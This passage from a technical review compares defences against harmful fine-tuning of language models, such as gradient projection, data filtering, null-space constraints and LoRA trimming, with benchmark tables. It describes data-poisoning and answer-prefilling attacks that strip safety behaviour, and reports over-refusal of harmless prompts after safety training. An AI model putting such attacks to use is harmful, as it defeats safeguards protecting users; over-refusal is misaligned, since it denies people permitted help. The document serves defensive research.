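| Mixing in safety data | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
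| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

SafeGrad's accuracy on the reviews was within about one percentage point of the accuracy from undefended training. Its results depended little on the weight of the safety gradient. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%.

When 5% of the data was harmful, mixing worked as well as SafeGrad and is simpler. SafeGrad did better at higher percentages, partly because of the KL loss. With 20% harmful data, projection gave a harmful score of 11.7% with the ordinary safety loss and 4.4% with the KL loss. The ordinary version used about twice as much GPU memory-time as undefended training, and the KL version nearly four times as much.

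It is harder to tell how much projection itself contributed. Mixing put about one safety example in each batch of ten, whereas SafeGrad computed a separate safety gradient at every step. Some of the gap between them may come from this extra safety training.

The benefit on harmless data is also uncertain. Yi and colleagues measured almost no conflict on clean data, which would leave projection with little to correct. Gao and colleagues found frequent conflict on ordinary film reviews, but their safety loss also rewards a partly disabled model for refusing, so the two measurements aren't directly comparable.

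### Removing harmful examples before training

Instead of correcting updates, a provider can remove the examples that cause the conflict. Filters that read the text miss some of them, because an example can weaken safety without containing anything openly harmful. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, therefore score each example by its expected effect on the model:

score = (gradient of the example's loss) · (gradient of the safety score)

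The safety score measures how strongly the model prefers "I", a common first word in refusals, to "Sure" at the start of its answer to a harmful prompt. A positive score for an example means a small training step on it would make a refusal less likely. One harmful prompt was enough to rank the examples usefully.

The provider first fine-tunes on all the data and runs a safety test. If the model fails, GradShield fits one or two bell curves to the scores to choose a cut-off, removes the examples above it and trains again from the original model. It can then adjust the cut-off and repeat. Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

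| Harmful share of the data | No defence | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | Not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | Not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

In another test, the harmful data changed the model's identity instead of containing openly dangerous answers. Harmful requests succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 53% with a Llama Guard text filter, and 1% with GradShield.

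Scoring the data takes about as long as one training pass, which Hu and colleagues count as 25% extra for a four-pass job. But if the first model fails its safety test, the provider also has to train again, so one round of filtering can bring the total from four passes to nearly nine. Clean datasets avoid this extra work because the first model passes the test.

GradShield scores examples only on the starting model, so it can miss conflict that develops during training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, choosing low-conflict examples before training did not prevent the damage. Filtering is therefore more promising for removing a distinct group of harmful examples than for preventing the general damage from benign fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also exclude attacks that hide harmful behaviour from the safety test.

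### Making the smallest correction that respects a limit

SafeGrad corrects every conflict it detects, even when the model is much safer than required. Entesari and Fazlyab instead correct the task gradient only as far as their chance constraint requires. G is their smooth measure of the share of damaged safety prompts, minus the share allowed. The constraint holds when G ≤ 0, and h is now the gradient of G.

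Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −g. The filter chooses the direction v closest to −g that satisfies

h · v ≤ −κG

where κ is a positive number. While there is room below the limit, this condition restricts how fast G can rise. Once the model exceeds the limit, G has to fall. The closest direction has a simple formula:

v = −(g + λh), with λ = max(0, (κG − g · h) / ‖h‖²)

With g = (3, 1) and h = (−1, 1) again, the correction depends on how much room is left:

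| Position | κG | λ | g + λh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well within the limit | −2 | 0 | (3, 1) |
| Close to the limit | −1 | 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) |
| At the limit | 0 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| Over the limit | 2 | 2 | (1, 3) |

At the limit, the filter takes the projected task step and adds nothing further for safety. In the last row, its step matches SafeGrad's. The filter recalculates λ at each step, so λ doesn't accumulate past violations as the multiplier in Safe RLHF does.

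Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, a single step may then use up all the room left before the constraint is violated, but it must completely remove any existing violation.

The guarantee that training stays within the limit assumes exact values of G and h and very small steps, but the filter estimates both values from batches of 10 safety examples. If 5% of safety prompts have become much worse, a random batch of 10 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. The experiments also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight, so the final step may not satisfy the condition exactly. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to allow for sampling errors.

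The filter needs an extra forward and backward pass for the safety batch. On Qwen-3.5-4B, each step took 2.01 times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step, compared with 2.38 times for SafeGrad.

### Results when half the data are harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab compared the filter with seven other defences on three models. They trained each model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, to produce the "aligned" reference. They then fine-tuned each aligned model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The tasks were labelling film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

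Each cell shows the harmful score followed by task accuracy, both in per cent. The defence results are averages over three runs. Vaccine and Booster change the earlier safety training to make it harder to undo, while SaLoRA, SafeLoRA and AsFT restrict how the weights can change.

| Model or defence | Qwen-3.5-4B, reviews | Qwen-3.5-4B, maths | Qwen-3.5-9B, reviews | Qwen-3.5-9B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, reviews | Llama-3.1-8B, maths |
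|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43 / 92 | 43 / 28 | 43 / 100 | 43 / 38 | 55 / 100 | 55 / 19 |
| Aligned reference | 35 / 94 | 35 / 17 | 55 / 98 | 55 / 25 | 79 / 83 | 79 / 18 |
| No defence | 55 / 97 | 64 / 63 | 67 / 98 | 68 / 30 | 91 / 100 | 89 / 36 |
| Vaccine | 69 / 96 | 70 / 38 | 60 / 99 | 69 / 23 | 85 / 96 | 84 / 14 |
| Booster | 67 / 94 | 72 / 43 | 63 / 95 | 62 / 60 | 89 / 100 | 91 / 34 |
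| Lisa | 49 / 97 | 53 / 29 | 61 / 96 | 62 / 52 | 89 / 100 | 85 / 43 |
| SaLoRA | 54 / 98 | 66 / 66 | 68 / 98 | 71 / 26 | 91 / 100 | 90 / 33 |
| SafeLoRA | 36 / 95 | 36 / 14 | 53 / 97 | 50 / 26 | 79 / 88 | 78 / 17 |
| SafeGrad | 45 / 97 | 50 / 54 | 60 / 98 | 61 / 32 | 83 / 100 | 82 / 36 |
| AsFT | 37 / 95 | 35 / 14 | 53 / 97 | 53 / 24 | 80 / 98 | 80 / 21 |
| Chance-constraint filter | 34 / 96 | 36 / 27 | 54 / 96 | 55 / 33 | 78 / 99 | 79 / 27 |

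On film reviews, the filter kept each model close to its reference level of harm, with accuracy of at least 96%. Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score rose only from 31% to 34% as the harmful share of the data went from 5% to 50%. On news stories, the filter also held harm at about the reference level, with accuracy of 90% to 93%.

Maths is a harder test because the models had more to learn. On Qwen-3.5-4B, SafeLoRA and AsFT kept harm low but prevented the model from learning the task. They reached only 14% accuracy, below the 17% of the reference model before fine-tuning. The filter reached 27%, which Entesari and Fazlyab present as the best result among methods that kept harm near the reference level. However, undefended training reached 63%, and the untouched base model scored 28%. The filtered model was therefore no more accurate than the base model, though it was somewhat safer.

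The 27% figure is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs. In a separate comparison on the same model and task, the filter scored only 14%, with a harmful score of 30%, and an ordinary multiplier method scored 16%, with a harmful score of 38%.

At lower shares of harmful data, SafeGrad strikes a different balance between accuracy and safety. With 5% harmful data, it reached 62% accuracy on maths and a harmful score of 42%, while the filter reached 40% and 39%. The filter's harmful score was three points lower, but its accuracy was 22 points lower. Neither method kept the harmful score at the reference level of 35%.

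A larger problem is that the extra safety training made the reference models more harmful, raising Llama's harmful score from 55% to 79% and Qwen-3.5-9B's from 43% to 55%. Because the limit is relative to the reference model, the filter preserved these faults. The base models had already been instruction-tuned, and the extra training on BeaverTails answers may have replaced better safety behaviour with worse.

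A safer reference didn't solve this. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried Antibody, a method that changes both the safety training and the later fine-tuning. After Antibody's safety training, Qwen-3.5-4B had a harmful score of 20%. Fine-tuning on film reviews raised it to 38% with the filter and 27% with Antibody's own fine-tuning method. On maths, the filter did better, with a harmful score of 35% compared with Antibody's 52%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the probability of fixed safe answers doesn't fully reflect the extra safety, and that a safer reference may need a tighter limit.

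### Why SafeGrad and Lisa scored worse in this comparison

SafeGrad's harmful scores were below 5% in the main tests by Yi and colleagues, but between 45% and 83% on film reviews here. The higher share of harmful data here explains only part of the difference, because SafeGrad scored 38% on Qwen-3.5-4B even when that share was 5%.

The reference model probably matters more. Yi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used the KL loss to preserve their original safety. In the later comparison, SafeGrad started from the retrained references, so the same loss pulled it towards a model that already gave many harmful answers. Relative to that starting point, SafeGrad added about three points of harm on Qwen-3.5-4B with 5% harmful data and about 10 with 50%, compared with about 8 and 20 for undefended training.

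The two studies' absolute scores are not comparable, because the studies also used different models and judges, and the later one trained for 20 passes instead of 10. Yi and colleagues judged answers with Llama Guard 3, while Entesari and Fazlyab used a BeaverTails classifier and counted an answer as harmful if any category scored above 0.4.

The comparison may also understate Lisa's performance because Entesari and Fazlyab set its penalty to ρ = 0.01, whereas Huang and colleagues used ρ = 1 by default. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ρ = 0.01 gave a harmful score of 50.0%, no better than the 49.0% without any penalty, while ρ = 1 gave 40.9%. The best value could differ between models, however.

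## Adding safety without losing general ability

When a developer trains a model to be safer, safety is the main objective and the constraint is to preserve the model's existing skills, such as reasoning and coding. Gradient projection can remove the part of the safety gradient that would damage these skills. Other researchers attribute the damage to the safety data and rewrite it to resemble the model's own text.

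### How much reasoning models lose

*Safety Tax* measured the loss on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model. The study fine-tuned all the weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, using two datasets in separate runs. In DirectRefusal, every prompt has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek-R1 model wrote long reasoning for each prompt. The scores are percentages:

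| Model | AIME 2024, competition maths | GPQA, graduate science | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered the reasoning score by only seven points. The two models ended at very different levels of safety, so the table doesn't show which dataset would reduce reasoning less at the same level of safety.

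SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score of another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, which casts doubt on the study's description of the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable. Training also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate at which Kim and colleagues saw a chat model lose its safety early in training, so gentler settings might preserve more reasoning.

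### Removing general-ability directions from the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues protect general ability with orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). They take a small reference dataset for each general skill and compute the gradient gᵢ of its loss ℓᵢ. For a small change Δ in the weights,

ℓᵢ(θ + Δ) ≈ ℓᵢ(θ) + gᵢ · Δ

so the loss stays level, to a first approximation, if gᵢ · Δ = 0. With several skills, Δ has to be at right angles to every gᵢ, and therefore to the whole subspace that they span. OGPSA converts the reference gradients into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, then removes the safety gradient's component along each. For a safety gradient h and two skills,

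h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂

Of all the directions that keep the reference losses level, −h′ lowers the safety loss fastest.

Suppose a model has three weights, the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (1, −2, 3). The inner products of the safety gradient with the reference gradients are 1 and −1, so an ordinary safety step would improve the first skill and damage the second. OGPSA reduces the safety gradient to (0, 0, 3), which changes neither skill. A small step then makes 9/14, or 64%, as much progress on safety as the ordinary step would. SafeGrad corrects a gradient only when there is a conflict, whereas OGPSA also removes the parts of the safety gradient that would improve general ability.

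In the main experiments, the reference data were 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. Sun and colleagues recomputed the two gradients every 30 steps during supervised fine-tuning and every five during DPO. The safety data were 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an "average gain" of 33.98% without OGPSA and 42.74% with it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 19.74% and 32.98%. The average gain is the mean percentage change from the starting model over ten benchmarks, four for safety and six for general ability. Large safety gains can therefore hide losses in general ability, and a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate the average.

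SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, dominates the average gain on Llama. Llama started at 1.90% on the test, fell to 0.28% with ordinary training and rose to 3.28% with OGPSA. These count as changes of −85% and +73%, and the gap between them adds 15.8 points to OGPSA's lead in average gain, which is only 13.2 points in total. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training has the higher average gain on Llama, 31.4% against 28.6%, while OGPSA keeps a small lead on Qwen, 48.5% against 47.1%.

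The individual scores are more informative. "Ordinary" here means the same two training stages without projection, and higher is better in every row:

| Test | Llama, start | Llama, ordinary | Llama, OGPSA | Qwen, start | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, refusal of toxic prompts | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| StrongReject, safety under jailbreaks | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
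| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| AdvGLUE, robustness to altered text | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

OGPSA most clearly improved instruction following, where it recovered more than half of the loss on Llama and nearly all of it on Qwen. On Llama, it also reduced the gain in refusals somewhat. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences may be noise.

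OGPSA preserved much more of the safety gain than mixing in 10,000 general examples did. With mixing, Qwen refused only 35.2% of the toxic WildChat prompts. For supervised fine-tuning alone, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, mixing took 4 hours 5 minutes, and ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes.

It is less clear what the reference gradients protect. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school maths problems, Qwen still scored 3.44% on SimpleQA after supervised fine-tuning with projection, compared with 0.79% without projection. Maths problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so perhaps any ordinary questions and answers provide a gradient that stops the model from declining to answer.

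### Keeping each layer's outputs fixed

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of individual layers instead of the average loss on a skill. Their method (NSPO) runs general prompts through the original model and records the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

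(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's outputs for those inputs don't change. Some steering methods apply the same condition without changing the weights.

Suppose a layer has weights (2, 1), and the recorded general inputs are all multiples of (1, 1). The layer's output for (1, 1) is 3. A harmful prompt produces the input (1, 0), and safety training would add (2, 0) to the weights to raise the output for it. That would also raise the output for (1, 1) from 3 to 5. NSPO keeps only the part of the change at right angles to the general inputs, which is (1, −1), so the new weights are (3, 0). The output for (1, 1) stays 3, while the output for the harmful prompt rises from 2 to 3. Because the layer is linear, its outputs for the general inputs stay the same for steps of any size, whereas OGPSA's approximation holds only for small steps.

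In a real model, thousands of recorded tokens leave few or no exactly null directions. NSPO therefore computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and treats those with eigenvalues up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ as null. If one row of W moves a distance a along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the squared changes in its outputs over the recorded tokens add up to λa². Moving along a direction with a small but nonzero eigenvalue therefore changes general outputs slightly.

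NSPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. Niu and colleagues drop the usual KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards the less safe reference model. In their comparison, GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but lost much of the safety, while NSPO kept most of both.

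The first three rows below give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. In the others, higher is better.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT, adversarial prompts | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
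| GSM8K, school maths | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate on instructions | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Both models improved on all seven safety tests. On the seven general tests, the largest drop was Llama's three points on AlpacaEval.

NSPO needed about 11,000 examples, 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, while the competing methods used the full dataset. But NSPO did no better with all the data, so it may have needed less simply because the remaining examples could add little to models that were already fairly safe.

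Some of the competing methods are also weak here. Safe RLHF raised Llama's HarmBench rate from 7.5% to 41.3% and cut its GSM8K score to 51.7%, so outperforming it on this model is only weak evidence for NSPO. BFPO, a stronger method, trains on both safety and general data. On Llama, it reached 4.2% on HarmBench and 78.3% on GSM8K, so NSPO was safer than BFPO but slightly worse at maths.

### What the guarantee covers

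Niu and colleagues say their proof shows that NSPO preserves the model's general capabilities. The proof covers only the recorded inputs, which came from 1,000 prompts on common sense, maths and code. In the two-weight example, an unrecorded general input of (1, 0.8) would produce an output of 2.8 before training and 3.0 after. If that input were recorded too, there would be no exact null direction left, and the layer couldn't learn anything.

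In the experiments, increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 prompts preserved more general ability but made the models less safe. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off had the opposite effect. Both settings therefore need the same trial and error as the coefficient in a weighted sum.

The guarantee also depends on the earlier layers. Niu and colleagues record K from the original model, so the equation protects a later layer only if that layer still receives the same inputs. Updates that lie exactly in the null space at every layer would ensure this, but directions with small eigenvalues allow small changes that can build up from layer to layer. An optimiser such as AdamW can also move the final update out of the null space.

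Niu and colleagues' measurements suggest that such changes occur. On general prompts, the model's internal representations shifted about as much under NSPO as under GRPO with the KL penalty. If the guarantee held exactly, the representations wouldn't shift at all on the recorded prompts. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence that NSPO preserves ability than the proof is.

### When a fixed projection goes stale

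Gradients change as the weights move, so a subspace computed at the start can stop protecting the right directions. This follows from the curvature argument that Springer and colleagues make about safety. Sun and colleagues tested it by varying how often they refreshed OGPSA's subspace during DPO on Qwen:

| Refresh | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 |
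| Never | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 |

Without refreshing, the projection did not protect SimpleQA performance, and the pattern was much the same with supervised fine-tuning. Refreshing fixed most of the problem, although instruction-following scores were lowest with the most frequent refreshing.

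Refreshing still doesn't restore ability that the model has already lost, because each new subspace protects the model as it is at that point. *SAVeR²*, which uses a similar projection, gives a bound on how much these losses can add up to:

total loss of reasoning ≤ (L/2) · Σ η² ‖d‖²

Here L limits how sharply the reasoning loss curves, η is the step size, d is the combined gradient, and the sum covers all training steps. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound. The proof assumes that the exact reasoning gradient is available at every step, whereas real training estimates it from small batches.

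NSPO computes its projection only once. In principle the projection stays valid, because updates exactly in the null space leave K unchanged. In practice, the projection doesn't remove every harmful change, and the small ones that remain make K out of date. Recomputing K from the partly trained model would then protect the shifted outputs instead of the original ones.

### Safety data in the model's own words

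Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, offer a different explanation for the loss of general ability. They argue that fine-tuning also teaches the model an unfamiliar way of reasoning, because other models or people usually write the safety data. *Safety Tax* had already suggested this after DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA when fine-tuned on SafeChain, a dataset whose answers came from a related model.

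Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), asks the model to restate each piece of safety reasoning and each answer in its own words. It replaces any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions with the original text, and then fine-tunes as usual. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The results after training were:

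| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, DGR | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

DGR recovered most of the loss on DirectRefusal but only 3.4 of the 17 points lost on STAR-1, which already contains careful, policy-based reasoning. Either the remaining losses of 9 to 16 points have some other cause, or the rewriting removed only part of the mismatch. On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, and DGR raised it to 60.1%.

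Xie and colleagues also found that models whose answers to maths problems had changed most since safety training were the least accurate. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that can no longer solve the problems will write different answers. In a better test, they kept the training set at 600 examples and varied how many were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewriting to 66.4% when all the examples were rewritten. However, a separate experiment with 600 unmodified examples gave 16.4% rather than 29.0%, so results may vary a lot between runs. Rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's fixed, short reasoning with more varied text, which could help even if the model's own style doesn't matter.

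LoRA training on a compressed version of the model gave the best result. With DGR data, it raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the starting point. The same procedure with the original data didn't change the safety scores, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the data, but the DGR run shows that safety can improve greatly without lowering the average reasoning score.

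### Training on the model's own answers

*ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further than rewriting and has the model write its own safe reasoning from scratch. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that even self-written data can damage reasoning if the answers stay fixed during training. In their method, the model writes new answers as it trains, and a frozen copy of the model, also given an instruction to be safe, supplies the target probabilities for each token. Compared with training on fixed answers, this improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning by 8.85 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

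Most of the useful correction falls on a few tokens. Fu and colleagues found the largest differences between the frozen copy and the original model in the first 10 tokens of an answer, where the model starts to comply or refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) found that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the training loss, and that style changes unrelated to safety distort general ability. This suggests how the two explanations may fit together, since imitating a different style changes the gradient in ways that safety doesn't need and that can conflict with other skills.

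*SAVeR²* combines both remedies. After a warm-up on 100 examples, the model trains by reinforcement learning on its own responses to safety and reasoning prompts. GPT-4o grades each response on whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the method removes the conflicting part.

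On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five maths, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Within that general average, the LiveCodeBench score fell more, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The general average rose by 1.5 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter version and by 0.5 points on the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

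Projection seems to explain only a small part of this. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and solved two fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems. The method also computes the reasoning gradient from only the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so it gives the least protection to the skills that safety training damages most.

Nobody has yet applied projection to both the original and rewritten versions of the same safety data, a comparison that would show how much each remedy contributes. For reasoning models, the evidence supports rewriting the data first, because DGR recovered 30 points on DirectRefusal and needs no change to the training procedure. Projection is better supported for chat models, where Niu and colleagues found almost no loss on most of their general tests.

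### Over-refusal

A model can keep its maths and coding scores and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. The main results for OGPSA and NSPO include no direct test for such refusals.

Xie and colleagues found that training s1.1-7B on just 10 safety examples raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But these models answered only 30% to 52% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while the original model answered all of them. A model trained on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also contains harmless prompts, answered 81%.

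*SAVeR²* has the same problem. The 7-billion-parameter model's main safety scores match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless test prompts, compared with 5% for the original model. Adding harmless prompts to the training data cut the refusal rate to 22% but lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%.

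## Limiting which weights move and how far

Gradient correction needs safety or general data throughout training. Other methods specify the allowed changes beforehand, then either train within those limits or trim the finished update to fit them. Most of these methods assume that safety depends on an identifiable part of the model or its output, such as certain directions in the weights, particular attention heads or the first words of an answer.

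### Trimming a finished update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use two public versions of the same model, the pretrained base model and the aligned chat model. For each weight matrix, the difference V = W_aligned − W_base holds everything that alignment training changed. The developer fine-tunes the chat model with LoRA as usual, which gives an update Δ. SafeLoRA then replaces Δ with CΔ, where

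C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

keeps only the part of Δ that lies in the directions V covers. It does this only where the cosine similarity between Δ and CΔ is below a threshold. The method needs no data, although choosing the threshold takes some testing. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned it between 0.1 and 1.0.

Hsu and colleagues prefer a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's main directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the strength of V in that direction, so it isn't a true projection. If V has two directions with strengths 0.3 and 0.4, then ‖V‖ is 0.5 and the factors are 0.18 and 0.32, so the method removes most of the update even in the directions it is meant to keep. For a square matrix, the average factor equals the root-mean-square entry of V, which is usually far below 1.

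The results on purely harmful data are consistent with SafeLoRA undoing nearly all of the training. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harm rating from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. SafeLoRA, applied to every layer, brought the rating back to 1.06. The model then scored 6.34 on a conversation test, compared with 6.31 before any fine-tuning.

A mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a better test, because the model also has something useful to learn. Ordinary LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 51%, but the model then answered 45% of harmful requests. Trimming about 11% of the adapted matrices reduced that share to 9% and left the summary score at 50%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 35% of the matrices needed trimming, and the share of harmful requests answered fell from 21% to 10%. Mixing in safety examples did slightly better on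 that model, at 8%.

### Penalising movement during training

*AsFT* uses the same two models but acts during training. It minimises

task loss + λ · ‖(I − C)Δ‖²

where I is the identity matrix, so the penalty applies to movement outside the alignment directions. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked about equally well. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10% harmful data, as harmful score / task score in per cent:

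| Task | No defence | SafeLoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| News topics | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| School maths | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |

If the base model isn't available, a variant estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from them. On news topics, its harmful score averaged 9.0% over five dataset sizes, compared with 3.2% for the main version and 14.8% without a defence.

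The evidence that harm lies outside the alignment direction is weaker than the evidence from these scores. Three models tolerated 13 to 67 times more movement along the alignment direction than along a harmful one, but the researchers found the harmful direction by training on harmful data. They also report that harmful updates are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006, but random directions are also almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.0085.

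How much the penalty restricts fine-tuning depends on how the developer computes C. If V is a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity and the penalty is zero. If the developer treats V as a single direction, the penalty covers almost every change, useful or harmful, and mainly limits how far the weights move.

### Protecting the outputs that signal harm

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, need no base model. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the chat model and record each adapted layer's outputs. The 32 directions that capture most of these outputs form the columns of a matrix U. During training, the adapter may add only

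(I − UUᵀ)BAx

to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input and B and A are the trainable LoRA matrices. The adapter therefore can't change the output along the protected directions.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the first signals harm. A harmful prompt produces (3, 0). An ordinary adapter might add (−2, 1), which weakens the harm signal from 3 to 1. SaLoRA blocks the change to the first output, so the adapter adds only (0, 1) and the result is (3, 1). NSPO would keep both outputs fixed, but only for recorded inputs. Changes in earlier layers can weaken both methods.

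The fixed filter also makes learning harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA learned common-sense reasoning worse than ordinary LoRA, so Li and colleagues started the adapter from parts of the original weights that matter for the task. With this change, SaLoRA's average accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for ordinary LoRA. The preparation added about seven minutes to a three-hour run.

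After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score was 23.7% with LoRA, 15.7% with SafeLoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. Mistral-7B's score was 47.8% before fine-tuning, then 82.5% with LoRA, 63.0% with SafeLoRA and 31.7% with SaLoRA. However, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the prompts used to compute U, and the fine-tuning data were harmless. When Entesari and Fazlyab made half the fine-tuning data harmful, SaLoRA offered almost no protection.

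### Holding the first few tokens in place

Refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The unaligned base model gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model gave harmful answers 42% of the time when they started each answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one.

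Harmful fine-tuning changes the opening tokens most, and quickly. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful score from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues therefore hold the model closest to the reference at the start of each answer. For the token at position t, let

dₜ = log π₀(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

with each probability conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Training minimises

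Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log(1 + exp(βₜdₜ))

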